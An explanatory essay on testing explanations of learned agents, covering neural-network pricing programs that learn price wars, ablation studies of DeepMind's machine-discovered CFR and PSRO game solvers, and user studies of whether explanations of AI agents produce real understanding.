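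Frick ran 100 simulations and forced each program in turn to make a one-period price cut. The cut was unprofitable in 36 percent of tests (95 percent interval, 30 to 43 percent). In all the runs where it was unprofitable, prices fell and then gradually recovered. When Frick repeated the unprofitable cuts for five periods, 83 percent stayed unprofitable. This is good evidence that some neural-network programs learn price wars that deter simple cuts.

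However, the 36 percent should be compared with the result after 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the competitive level and the cut was unprofitable in 41 percent of tests. A price cut gains little when prices are already low, so an unprofitable cut does not by itself show that the programs have learned to punish. The recovery pattern in the successful runs is better evidence of punishment than the percentage.

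Most of the profitable cuts gained very little. Three quarters of all tested cuts gained less than 0.02 percent. That gain is averaged over 100 periods, so it equals less than 2 percent of a single period's profit. About a fifth of the simulations with profitable cuts still showed a price war, but it was too weak to deter the cut, like the mild price war in the invented example.

Profits were also lower than in the Q-learning studies, at about 30 percent of the extra profit a monopoly would make. Frick attributes the remaining high prices to programs that charge them regardless of what the rival does. In one run examined in detail, prices returned to the high level after a small cut but settled near the competitive level after a larger one. A summary of the two programs in that run would have to mention the size of the cut, which made almost no difference to the Q-learning programs.

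Frick calls the successful strategies "mutual best responses", but the tests covered only one-period cuts and repeated cuts at a fixed price. The audit found its large gains by searching for the best plan of any kind. No one has done this for the neural-network programs, so we don't know whether their price wars deter a seller that plans ahead.

### Five tests for one sentence

These disputes suggest five tests that the explanation "they keep prices high by punishing whoever undercuts" would have to pass. The table shows results for Q-learning programs.

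| Test | What the sentence predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Force a price cut | The other price falls | It falls in 99% of pairs |
| Force a price rise | No retaliation | The other price falls in 94% of pairs |
| Compare profits with and without cutting | Cutting loses money | A one-period cut loses in 92% of pairs, but the best plan gains 17.5% on average |
| Hide the rival's price | High prices disappear | They disappear if the programs have no memory, but can persist if each remembers its own last price |
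| Change the partner | Each program still punishes cuts | Most of the price increase disappears, and a forced cut has no visible effect |

The sentence clearly passes only the first test. It passes the third for the simplest kind of price cut, which the 2020 study examined most closely. The word "by" is the hardest part to defend. The effect of patience suggests that future losses help keep prices high, but Courthoud's programs kept prices high when neither program could react to the other.

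A faithful summary of the Q-learning programs therefore needs more words, and it has to name the partner:

Two programs that trained together usually keep prices well above the competitive level. If one program's price is forced up or down for a single period, the other program usually lowers its price, and both return to their old prices after about five periods. This makes a single price cut unprofitable in most cases, but a seller that plans several periods ahead can usually gain. When the programs are paired with new partners, prices fall most of the way back to the competitive level until the programs have learned again.

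## Which parts of a machine-discovered game solver matter

The sentence about the pricing programs described a strategy they had learned. A game solver computes strategies, so an explanation of one has to cover why those strategies are good. In 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind used a language model to write and rewrite such solvers. They then removed parts of the best program to see which ones mattered, and found that the part it was named after made little difference on new games.

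### Regret, averages and exploitability

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) is a family of methods for games with hidden information, such as poker. The program plays against itself for many iterations. After each one, it calculates each action's regret, which is how much more the action would have earned than the strategy the program used. Regret matching then chooses each action with probability proportional to its total regret so far, counting negative totals as zero.

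Rock-paper-scissors shows how this works, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss:

| Round | Strategy (rock, paper, scissors) | Opponent plays | Regrets in this round | Total regrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | rock | 0, 1, −1 | 0, 1, −1 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 0 | scissors | 2, 0, 1 | 2, 1, 0 |
| 3 | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | | | |

In round 2, paper loses a point and rock would have won one, so rock's regret is 2. CFR calculates regret the same way at every decision point in a larger game.

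The output is the average of the strategies from all iterations. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, this average approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, as Zhang, McAleer and Sandholm note in *Faster Game Solving via Hyperparameter Schedules*. Exploitability measures a strategy's distance from equilibrium by how much more it loses to a perfect opponent than an equilibrium strategy would. Always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, and mixing the three actions equally has an exploitability of 0. The third strategy in the table loses 0.67 points per round to a perfect opponent, while the average of all three loses 0.22.

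Early iterations can greatly slow CFR down. Brown and Sandholm (2018), in *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization*, give the example of three actions with payoffs of 0, 1 and −1,000,000. CFR starts by trying all three equally, and the third is so bad that the other two look almost equally good by comparison. CFR then needs 471,407 iterations to settle on the best action, but only 970 if later iterations count for more.

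Their solver, Discounted CFR, therefore shrinks the old totals at every iteration t:

$$\text{positive totals}\times\frac{t^{\alpha}}{t^{\alpha}+1},\qquad \text{negative totals}\times\frac{t^{\beta}}{t^{\beta}+1}$$

The default settings are α = 1.5 and β = 0. At iteration 500, the program keeps 99.99 percent of a positive total and half of a negative one, so an action that once did badly soon gets another chance.

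### Five components from an automatic search

The DeepMind researchers used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model proposes changes to a program, a computer runs and scores each new version, and good versions become the starting point for further changes. The language model could rewrite three functions, which add up the regrets, turn the totals into the next strategy, and average the strategies. The search produced Volatility-Adaptive Discounted CFR, or VAD-CFR. Its source code has five main components:

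1. It tracks volatility, a running average of how large recent regrets have been. When volatility is high, old totals shrink faster.
2. It discounts positive and negative totals differently. In calm periods, α is 1.5 and β is −0.1.
3. It multiplies every positive new regret by 1.1.
4. It chooses the next strategy "optimistically", giving the latest regret extra weight as a forecast of the next one. This weight starts at 1 and falls to a half by iteration 100, or lower if volatility is high.
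5. It leaves the first 500 iterations out of the average strategy, then weights the later ones by their number and the size of their regrets.

The prompts may help explain why the program has so many parts. Three quarters of them asked for a new idea or an unconventional modification, and only a fifth told the language model to focus on simplifying the code.

Some of the constants also look specific to the games used in the search. For example, the program sets volatility to its maximum when the average regret is 2 or more. Multiplying every payoff in a game by 100 would not change how anyone should play it, but it could keep VAD-CFR at maximum volatility for most of a run. Discounted CFR would behave exactly as before, because its rules depend only on the proportions between regrets.

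### What the first version of the paper said

The first version of the DeepMind paper reported that VAD-CFR matched or beat the best existing solvers in 10 of 11 games. It called the averaging schedule "perhaps the most interesting discovery", and the later tests support that view. But it credited the solver's results in Liar's Dice, a bluffing game, to adaptive discounting and the boost to positive regrets without reporting results with these removed.

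It also included a shortened code listing that gets one component wrong. The listing gives the discount on negative totals as (t/(t+1))^β, but the full code in the appendix uses t^β/(t^β+1). With β = −0.1, the full code keeps about 35 percent of a negative total at iteration 500, while the listing's formula makes the total slightly more negative. In a solver rebuilt from the listing, an action's past failures would count against it almost indefinitely, while in the real solver their effect disappears within a few iterations. The listing looks like a plain abbreviation of the code, so a reader would find the error only by running it or comparing the formulas.

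### What the removal tests found

An ablation, or removal test, involves removing one component, rerunning the solver and comparing the results. In the later version, the researchers ran ablations on the training games, which AlphaEvolve had used to score programs, and on separate test games. The whole suite had 18 games.

They compared solvers by log-improvement. For one game, such a score has the form log(e₀/e), where e is the solver's exploitability and e₀ is that of a reference solver. Cutting exploitability from 0.1 to 0.01 counts as much as cutting it from 0.01 to 0.001, so games with large exploitability do not dominate the result. In a comparison of two solvers, the reference cancels out.

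| Change to VAD-CFR | Training games | Test games |
|---|---|---|
| Remove volatility tracking | −0.842 | −0.029 |
| Remove the 500-iteration delay before averaging | −5.256 | −2.003 |
| Replace it with the distilled solver | −0.802 | +0.119 |

If these are averages of natural logarithms, removing volatility tracking multiplies exploitability by roughly 2.3 on the training games and raises it by 3 percent on the test games. Removing the delay multiplies it by about 190 on the training games and 7 on the test games. With base-10 logarithms the factors would be larger but would rank the same way.

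Volatility tracking therefore helps the solver on the games it was tuned for but adds almost nothing on the others, while the delay matters on both. Saying that the solver works because it adapts to volatility is partly true of the training games but a poor explanation of the results on new ones.

The delay could have a large effect. The solvers ran for 1,000 iterations, and if each strategy is weighted by the square of its iteration number, the first 500 strategies make up an eighth of the average. If those early strategies are poor and the later ones are very good, that eighth can account for most of the remaining exploitability.

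### A shorter solver and a description of the longer one

The researchers then wrote a simpler solver, Warm-started Optimistic Predictive CFR (WOP-CFR), which keeps the delayed start to averaging and the optimistic forecast. It does slightly better than VAD-CFR on the test games and clearly worse on the training games. The researchers conclude that a "minimal algorithmic core" drives generalisation, meaning performance on games that the search did not use.

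Two results together give fairly good evidence for this. The removal test shows that VAD-CFR needs the delay to do well on new games, and WOP-CFR does well on them without most of the other parts. Either result alone would be weaker evidence, because a part can be necessary without being sufficient, and a different solver might succeed for different reasons.

WOP-CFR is still a new solver, not a description of VAD-CFR. The gap of 0.802 on the training games means that the simplification left out something that was improving the results. An explanation of VAD-CFR that mentioned only the delay and the forecast would account reasonably well for why it works on new games, but poorly for why it does so well on the games it was tuned for.

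Even on the test games, the better score doesn't show that the two solvers work alike. Similarly, the logistic regression flew the moon lander better than the policy it imitated, but that didn't show that the two worked alike. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) distinguishes how closely a "student" neural network matches the "teacher" network whose outputs it was trained on (fidelity) from how well it performs on new data (generalisation). A student with the same design as its teacher fails to match it and generalises better as a result. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak correlation between student-teacher agreement and student performance in language models.

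In the DeepMind study, people distilled the solver by rewriting its code, but the distinction between faithfulness and success still applies. Two solvers can reach equally low exploitability by different routes, and some games have more than one equilibrium. Researchers could test whether WOP-CFR is faithful to VAD-CFR by running both on the same game and comparing their strategies at each decision point in every iteration.

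### When parts depend on each other

In the table, removing volatility tracking alone worsens performance on the training games by 0.842. Oddly, WOP-CFR, which lacks volatility tracking and other parts, does worse by only 0.802. On the test games, removing volatility tracking alone makes the solver slightly worse, while WOP-CFR does better than the full solver.

This can happen when parts are tuned to one another. Suppose a solver with parts A and B scores 10:

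| Parts removed | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | – |
| A | 7 | 3 |
| B | 6 | 4 |
| A and B | 9 | 1 |

Adding the single costs would predict a loss of 7 from removing both, but the real loss is 1. The difference is the interaction:

$$\text{interaction}=\text{cost}(A,B)-\text{cost}(A)-\text{cost}(B)=1-3-4=-6$$

Here each part mostly corrects for the other, so removing one leaves the other uncorrected. The interaction can also be positive, as when A and B do the same job. Removing either one then does no harm, but removing both does severe harm, as with the two slow cars, either of which would have caused the lane change.

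Judging by its source code, VAD-CFR's delay in averaging probably corrects for the way it weights strategies. The weight of each strategy in the average rises steeply with the size of the regrets at that iteration. Suppose the largest regret is 1 at iteration 100 and close to zero at iteration 900. Weighting by the square of the iteration number alone would give the early strategy 1.2 percent of the late one's weight, but the full formula gives it 24 percent. The delay keeps such early, unsettled strategies out of the average, which may be partly why it matters so much in VAD-CFR. Removing it might do less harm in a solver with plainer weights.

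*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) proves a related point about experiments that alter the internal components of neural networks. Scores for single components need not predict the effect of changing several at once, because interactions between components appear only when they change together. The paper mentions an earlier finding that knocking out an entire language model did less damage than knocking out one of its circuits.

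The thorough solution is to test every combination of components. *HyperSHAP* (2025) does this for the settings of learning programs, comparing all possible subsets instead of switching settings one at a time. A solver with five components would have 32 versions to test, whereas removing one component at a time would require six, including the full program. Testing all 32 seems feasible for games small enough to calculate exploitability exactly.

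Testers also have to decide what replaces a removed part. One of the DeepMind tests set β to 1.5 so that positive and negative totals would fade at the same rate. At iteration 500, that keeps 99.99 percent of a negative total, compared with 35 percent in VAD-CFR and 50 percent in Discounted CFR. A bad result would show only that 1.5 is a poor setting for this solver. To judge the discovery, a reader would need a comparison between the machine-discovered −0.1 and the 0 that people had already chosen.

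Removal tests were also hard to interpret in a later project from Google DeepMind. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) evolved programs that choose moves by simulating possible continuations of a game. They removed the four main components of one program, one at a time. Every removal made the program worse in games where neural networks evaluated the positions, but the effects in other games were mixed. The researchers suggest that the components act jointly.

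Another of their tests shows that a component's value depends on how performance is measured. The search had also evolved a component that guesses hidden information, such as an opponent's cards. Adding it raised exploitability from 0.91 to 1.21 in Leduc poker, a very small poker game, and from 0.47 to 0.57 in Liar's Dice. The search had scored programs by their results against particular opponents, not by exploitability. Li and colleagues explain that a perfect opponent can deceive a program that relies on assumptions about how its opponents play.

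### The second solver

The DeepMind researchers also evolved SHOR-PSRO, a variant of policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which build up a collection of strategies for each player. In each round, PSRO calculates a mixture of the strategies so far and adds the best reply to it. SHOR-PSRO calculates the mixture by blending regret matching with a preference for the best single strategy, and the share of that preference falls from 30 to 5 percent during training. The first version of the paper again emphasised the elaborate parts, presenting this blending and its schedule as the main discoveries. The distilled solver, Projection Matching PSRO, does about as well without them. It is named after a projection of the payoffs, which appears to be the step that subtracts the average payoff of all the strategies. That step is a single line in SHOR-PSRO's code, and the first version's list of mechanisms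 leaves it out. On sets of 1,000 random games with three to five players, both solvers reached lower exploitability than every established method in the comparison. The distilled one started more slowly but had caught up or moved ahead by the middle of the run in the larger games.

### One search and no proof

The researchers caution that their results come from one search run, that people judged which parts to keep in the distilled solvers, and that they have no proof that the solvers converge.

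Another search could produce a different program with different important parts. Li and colleagues ran five independent searches and got five different sets of formulas. In *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026), a study of language models that evolve game strategies, sudden improvements came anywhere between iterations 80 and 370 of a 400-iteration search. The study describes its removal tests, each run once, as "suggestive rather than conclusive".

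An early DeepMind trial with a different set of training games produced a solver with no 500-iteration delay, but its weights rise so steeply that the first 500 of 1,000 strategies make up less than 2 percent of the average. The two searches thus found different ways of nearly ignoring the early strategies, which supports the general idea of giving those strategies little weight more than the specific rule of a 500-iteration delay.

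The researchers used their judgement to choose which parts to keep, and that choice affects the scores. If they already knew the test results when they chose, the 0.119 advantage on the test games may partly reflect that choice. Testing on new games would show whether it does.

The missing proof matters most for runs of other lengths. For Discounted CFR, Brown and Sandholm proved that the distance from equilibrium shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by the square root of the number of iterations. Without such a proof, the evidence for VAD-CFR and WOP-CFR covers only the games and run lengths that the researchers tried. The prompt did not include the run length of 1,000 iterations, but the search kept programs that scored well at that length, so it could still have favoured an averaging delay suited to it. In a run of 10,000 iterations, the first 500 strategies would make up about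 0.01 percent of an average weighted by the square of the iteration number, so leaving them out would change little, while in a run of 400, VAD-CFR would not have started averaging.

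## Testing whether non-specialists grasp the mechanism

The removal tests on VAD-CFR can show that an explanation of the solver is true, but only a test on people can show that readers understand how the solver works. Studies that report on readers' understanding may have measured whether readers liked the explanation, whether they felt they understood it, whether they could predict the next action, or whether they could answer questions that require understanding the mechanism.

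The two robots that always leave by different doors can illustrate all four. Suppose they are the pair that reads a common clock, and a reader has just finished a short explanation of them.

| What the study measures | Sample question |
|---|---|
| Liking | How satisfying was this explanation, from 1 to 5? |
| Feeling of understanding | How well do you understand how the robots avoid each other, from 1 to 7? |
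| Predicting the next action | Robot A is heading for the left door. Which door will robot B take? |
| Grasp of the mechanism | Someone pushes A through the left door, whichever door it was about to take. How often will B go left too? |

A reader can answer the prediction question just by noticing that the robots never collide, or even while wrongly believing that B watches A. The mechanism question separates these readers, who will probably say "never", from those who know about the clock and can give the right answer, "about half the time".

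### What a satisfaction scale measures

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) provides a widely used set of rating questions. After working with a system, users rate from 1 to 5 how much they agree with eight statements: that they understand how the system works, that the explanation is satisfying, complete, detailed enough and useful to their goals, and that it shows them how to use the system, how accurate the system is and when to trust it. The scale therefore combines how much users like the explanation with how well they feel they understand the system, and it doesn't test whether their understanding is correct.

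Hoffman and colleagues tested whether the scale separates good explanations from bad ones. Eight volunteers rated explanations of everyday technology, such as a car's cruise control. The good versions averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00. The published scale only goes up to 40, so the volunteers probably used an earlier draft with nine statements. The reported test statistic (F = 0.455) doesn't fit its p-value of just under 0.08, but 4.55 would, so the decimal point is probably misplaced. If so, the difference narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance.

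The bad explanations were sparse and included irrelevant details as well as some false statements, so the result doesn't show whether readers would mark down an explanation that is false but well written.

Hoffman and colleagues suggest asking users to predict what the system will do and justify the prediction, or to find mistakes planted in an explanation, rather than relying on ratings alone. They also advise using more than one of these tasks, because the results can disagree. In an earlier study they cite, people ran a simulated industrial process well although their understanding of it was limited and sometimes wrong.

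### The illusion of explanatory depth

People tend to overrate how well they understand mechanisms. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure that the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil used to show this in 2002. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood how 48 items worked, such as a zip or a can opener. They then explained four of the items in writing, step by step, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's account. When they rated their understanding again, their ratings were lower. People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

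*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may confuse knowing how to operate a device with understanding how its parts produce its behaviour. Someone who asks "How does this work?" while pairing a phone with a speaker wants instructions, not an explanation of short-range radio. Similarly, an operator who knows that two robots never collide may mistake this for understanding how they avoid collisions.

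Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, found the illusion of explanatory depth with AI explanations too. Readers felt they understood the system less well after the researchers tested their understanding. The study had 40 supervised participants and 107 online workers, all without a technical background. Each saw 16 loan requests, with shading to show how much each detail had contributed to the system's prediction of whether the borrower would default. The study did not involve explanations of agents.

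Chromik and colleagues had expected this partly because explanations of single decisions don't show how the inputs interact. A reader who sees how a low income affected a few decisions may believe they know how it affects all of them. Similarly, a rescue operator who has read explanations of ten single moves may believe they understand the robot's whole policy.

### Comparing ratings with answers

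Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that ratings measure users' opinions, while an explanation should change what people can do. They list tasks with checkable answers: predicting the agent's next actions, its overall goal or its next sub-goal, and finding a change to the situation that would alter its choice. For settings where people work with agents, the paper also lists measures of the team's results and how often its members get in one another's way.

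Each task has a weakness. The next action may be easy to guess, and knowing it explains little if the agent takes hundreds of actions to reach a goal. Testing whether people can identify the goal requires several agents trained for different goals. Gyevnar and Towers recommend including a group that gets no explanations, to measure how well people do by guessing. Changing the situation comes closest to testing whether people grasp the mechanism, but Gyevnar and Towers do not list replacing an agent's partner, which mattered for the pricing programs.

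*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could identify an agent's goal from explanations. The researchers trained four agents to play *Ms. Pac-Man* alone: one to eat dots, one to eat energy pills and ghosts, one to survive and one to die as fast as possible. A hundred online participants, recruited in North America and Britain through Prolific, saw four types of explanation and chose the agent's goal from the four options, so guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

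| Explanation | Goal identified | Rated understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment from the agent's training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Rewards the agent expects over its next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| The agent's next action, in words | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Image highlighting what influenced the action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People felt they understood the next-action sentence almost as well as the video, but they identified the goal about half as often from the sentence. Their "very confident" answers based on the sentence were right 21 percent of the time. Confidence was a better guide with the video, where accuracy rose from 31 percent for "unconfident" answers to 60 percent for "very confident" ones. The paper's warning against self-reports therefore holds for most of its explanations, but not for the video.

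The description of expected rewards worked well only for the agent whose goal was to die, which people identified 50.5 percent of the time. It was the only agent with negative expected rewards, so people could identify its goal from the minus sign alone. Accuracy for the other three goals was close to chance, which the averages don't show.

*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) found that people were equally satisfied with useful explanations and empty ones. The 189 participants, US adults recruited through Prolific, learned to choose the age at which someone should file for a state pension. The correct answers came from a calculator, not from a learned agent. After each practice case, one group read a reason, for example that a person with a long life ahead should file later to get higher monthly payments. Another group read a sentence with no new information, such as that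 filing at 70 would bring this person the most benefits in the long run. A third group got no explanation.

When participants worked on new cases without help, their average error was 2.52 years after useful explanations, 3.05 after empty ones and 2.87 after none. Useful explanations were significantly better than empty ones. They were also significantly better than no explanation when performance was measured by the bonuses participants earned for accuracy, but not when it was measured by years of error. The two groups given explanations rated their satisfaction with the program within half a point of each other on a seven-point scale. Participants who did better on the test also rated the practice and the explanations' usefulness higher, so these ratings may partly reflect how well they thought they were doing.

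Ratings can still indicate whether people would be willing to use an explanation. Gyevnar and Towers also want to know whether people's confidence matches their accuracy, since someone who is confidently wrong may be worse off than someone who has read nothing. Asking for the same rating before and after a test shows whether, and by how much, the test lowers people's sense that they understand.

### Readers who could describe an agent but not predict it

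Even tests with right answers can give conflicting results. For *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) recruited 124 students, none of whom majored in computer science or had taken an AI course. The students watched a single agent play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decision points, the agent had to attack one of four areas of the map. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points for damage to its friends or itself.

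Participants predicted each attack before seeing it. Afterwards, one group saw only the outcome. A second group also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the game that most affect the agent's estimates. A third saw bars showing each type of reward the agent expected from each option, and a fourth saw both the maps and the bars.

At the end, every participant described how the agent made its decisions. The researchers marked the descriptions mainly on four basic ideas, such as that the agent tries to maximise its score. Participants who had seen both explanations scored significantly higher than those who had seen neither. Eight participants, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed a flaw: the agent predicted penalties for hitting its friends even when it was attacking enemies. It had learned its estimates while still making some random moves, which sometimes hit friends, and the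 estimates still included that risk after the random moves had stopped.

The explanations did not bring a similar gain in prediction. No group improved over time, and accuracy depended heavily on the situation. When the agent attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest of its kind, no group did better than chance. At three other points, participants with both explanations did worst and those with neither did best. At one of these, a participant without explanations correctly predicted that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. The same reasoning misled another participant at a different point, where 77 percent of predictions were wrong. A test made up only of situations where this rule of thumb works would have favoured people who knew less about the agent.

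Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2022), in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, tested saliency maps on 133 workers from the website Mechanical Turk. They watched short clips of three agents that each played *Pac-Man* alone and had been rewarded differently. Some workers saw randomly chosen clips, and others saw clips chosen by a version of HIGHLIGHTS, which picks moments when the choice of action matters most. Half of each group saw saliency maps overlaid on the clips.

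Participants selected the objects that mattered most to each agent, described its strategy, and said which of two agents they would want to play for them. People who saw the HIGHLIGHTS clips selected objects better and were also more satisfied, so ratings and performance agreed here. Adding saliency maps made no significant difference, though there were signs that they helped people describe strategies when the clips were well chosen. Most participants didn't mention the maps when they justified their answers. Seeing what an agent attends to is of little use to readers who don't know what it implies, like the participant who couldn't tell whether to prefer an agent that "looked" around the board or one that concentrated on a small area.

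### Eight experienced players and a causal graph

Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, come closer to explaining a team. Their agent plays MicroRTS, a small war game in which each side centrally controls many units. The explanation is a graph of how the numbers of units affect one another. For example, one chain of arrows shows that more blue barracks lead to more blue ranged units, which reduce the number of red heavy units.

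The readers were eight people recruited through a graduate students' mailing list. Each had played strategy games for more than seven years, and they averaged over 1,000 hours of play. One of them thought beginners would catch on quickly, but the study included no beginners.

Participants rated the graphs for particular situations 4.63 out of 5 for helping them understand what the agents were doing. This rating measures how well participants felt they understood, and they gave it after the experimenter had clarified at least one point. One participant was at first confused by two units that each reduced the other, and needed help to see this as a trade-off in production.

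The prediction test is better evidence. All eight answers were correct with the graph, compared with four of eight when participants could instead look back at earlier moments and see how much each feature mattered. If each person answered one question in each condition, as the totals suggest, four people did better with the graph and none did worse. A split that lopsided, in either direction, would occur by chance about one time in eight. At least one question also seems answerable by following an arrow, since participants had to say which allied unit would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy units. The robot-team studies had a similar problem with copying from the text. Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller call the evidence exploratory and say that the graph is meant to match the agent's behaviour, not its internal reasoning, so even a reader who understood the graph perfectly might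 not know the mechanism.

### A test for a 50-word summary

These studies suggest how to design a better test. The clock-reading robots make a good example because sensible robots would look where they were going, and these don't. Here is a faithful summary in exactly 50 words:

> Two robots leave a room together, each through one of two doors. They read the same clock. On even seconds, robot A takes the left door and robot B takes the right one. On odd seconds, they swap. Neither robot looks at the other, and only the clock affects which door each one takes.

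The following version, also 50 words, is just as fluent but false:

> Two robots leave a room together, each through one of two doors. Robot A chooses first, and takes the left door about half the time. Robot B watches which way A is heading and takes the other door. If A changes course, B changes too, so the robots never collide.

The test then has six steps:

1. Run the robots in every situation the test will cover, and take the correct answers from what they do. The summary cannot serve as the answer key, because it may be wrong.
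2. Show all participants the same few recordings of normal runs, then assign them at random to one of three groups. One group reads the faithful summary, one the false summary and one nothing.
3. Ask how well they understand the robots, then take the text away.
4. Ask about held-out situations, which neither the recordings nor the summaries mention. Include some with a changed partner.
5. Ask for the rating of understanding again.
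6. Repeat the test with new questions a week later, without showing the summary again. Then tell the group with the false summary the truth.

For each situation below, participants say whether the robots will take the same door never, about half the time or always.

| Situation | Correct answer | Answer implied by the false summary |
|---|---|---|
| Both leave together, as usual | never | never |
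| B leaves one second after A | always | never |
| The lights fail, so neither can see the other | never | about half the time |
| A second copy of A replaces B | always | about half the time |

If B leaves a second late, one robot chooses on an odd second and the other on an even one, so both end up at the same door. Darkness makes no difference because the robots don't look. The changed partner follows the same rule as A, so the two collide every time.

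People who assume the robots are sensible will get most of the altered situations wrong. The correct answers also vary, so nobody can do well by always predicting a collision. These questions matter because readers fall back on what they would do themselves. When participants in the *Ms. Pac-Man* study knew only the agent's next action, they chose "survive" 144 times and "lose a life" 86 times, although each was correct 100 times. Towers and colleagues suspect that participants preferred sensible goals, but participants chose eating pills and ghosts, also a sensible goal, only 59 times.

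The prediction gain is the difference between the faithful group and the group with no summary. The false group is there to check the questions. If its members do as well as those who read the faithful summary, the questions don't depend on the mechanism. Shymanski and colleagues consider false explanations generally unsuitable as a baseline and used empty ones instead, though they think comparing the different kinds of bad explanation would be valuable. An empty text shows whether reading anything helps, but it gives readers no wrong belief for the questions to expose. Such comparisons seem to be rare in teaching research as well. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* reports no known earlier work comparing how well people understand correct videos and ones containing misconceptions.

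The delayed test matters because an operator may read the summary during training and need it weeks later. The participants should also resemble the people who will depend on the explanation. Online workers are closer to the general public than students are, but they have less reason to pay attention than someone whose safety depends on the robots. A language-model judge, like the one that read the driving explanations, cannot replace human participants, because its answers would show only what the model can infer.

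### How many answers the test needs

Suppose 55 percent of answers are correct without the summary and 70 percent with it. A common standard is to accept a 5 percent risk of finding a difference where none exists and to want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. These choices give the values 1.96 and 0.84 in the formula for the number of answers in each group:

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[0.55\times0.45+0.70\times0.30\big]}{(0.70-0.55)^2}\approx160$$

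The number rises steeply as the difference shrinks. Telling 55 percent from 60 percent takes about 1,530 answers per group.

The formula assumes the answers are independent, but answers from one person are not. Someone who has misunderstood the clock will get several questions wrong for the same reason. If each person answers m questions and any two of their answers have a correlation of r, the required number of answers grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. With eight questions each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.7, so each group needs 272 answers, or 34 people instead of 20. With a correlation of 0.3, it needs 62 people.

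Three groups of 34 require 102 people in total. If one in five fails to return for the delayed test, each group has to start with 43. Comparing every pair of groups would require more people, because each extra comparison adds another chance of a false positive. Adding people also cannot make up for testing too few situations. In the strategy-game study, the best-performing group changed from one decision point to the next, so a test with only three or four situations could easily favour the wrong explanation.

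### Why comprehension needs its own score

A reader can understand a false summary perfectly. In the test above, such a reader would get all three altered situations wrong, but in normal runs would always predict B's door correctly after seeing A's. A reader of the faithful summary who mixes up odd and even seconds would always name the wrong door when given only the clock. If the test contained only these two kinds of questions about normal runs, the reader of the false summary could pass and the reader of the faithful one could fail.

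A single accuracy figure combines two things. Let f be the share of questions for which the summary implies the correct answer, and c the share for which the reader gives the answer that the summary implies. Suppose each question has three options, and a reader who departs from the summary picks one of the other two at random. If misreadings are equally common whether the summary is right or wrong, then

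$$\text{accuracy}=fc+\tfrac12(1-f)(1-c)$$

The second term covers cases where the summary is wrong but the reader misreads it and happens to get the right answer. If a summary is completely faithful and readers follow it 60 percent of the time, accuracy is 60 percent. If a summary is right on only 80 percent of questions but readers follow it 90 percent of the time, accuracy is 73 percent. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would choose the less faithful summary, when it would be better to rewrite the faithful one more clearly.

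Researchers can measure comprehension separately from faithfulness by comparing readers' answers with what the summary implies. To measure faithfulness, they compare what the summary implies with what the agents do. This requires no readers, but someone must work out the implications before seeing the agents' behavior. If people can't agree on what the summary implies for some situation, the summary is too vague to test there, and the researchers should report how often that happens. Otherwise a vague summary could score high on faithfulness because it makes few predictions.
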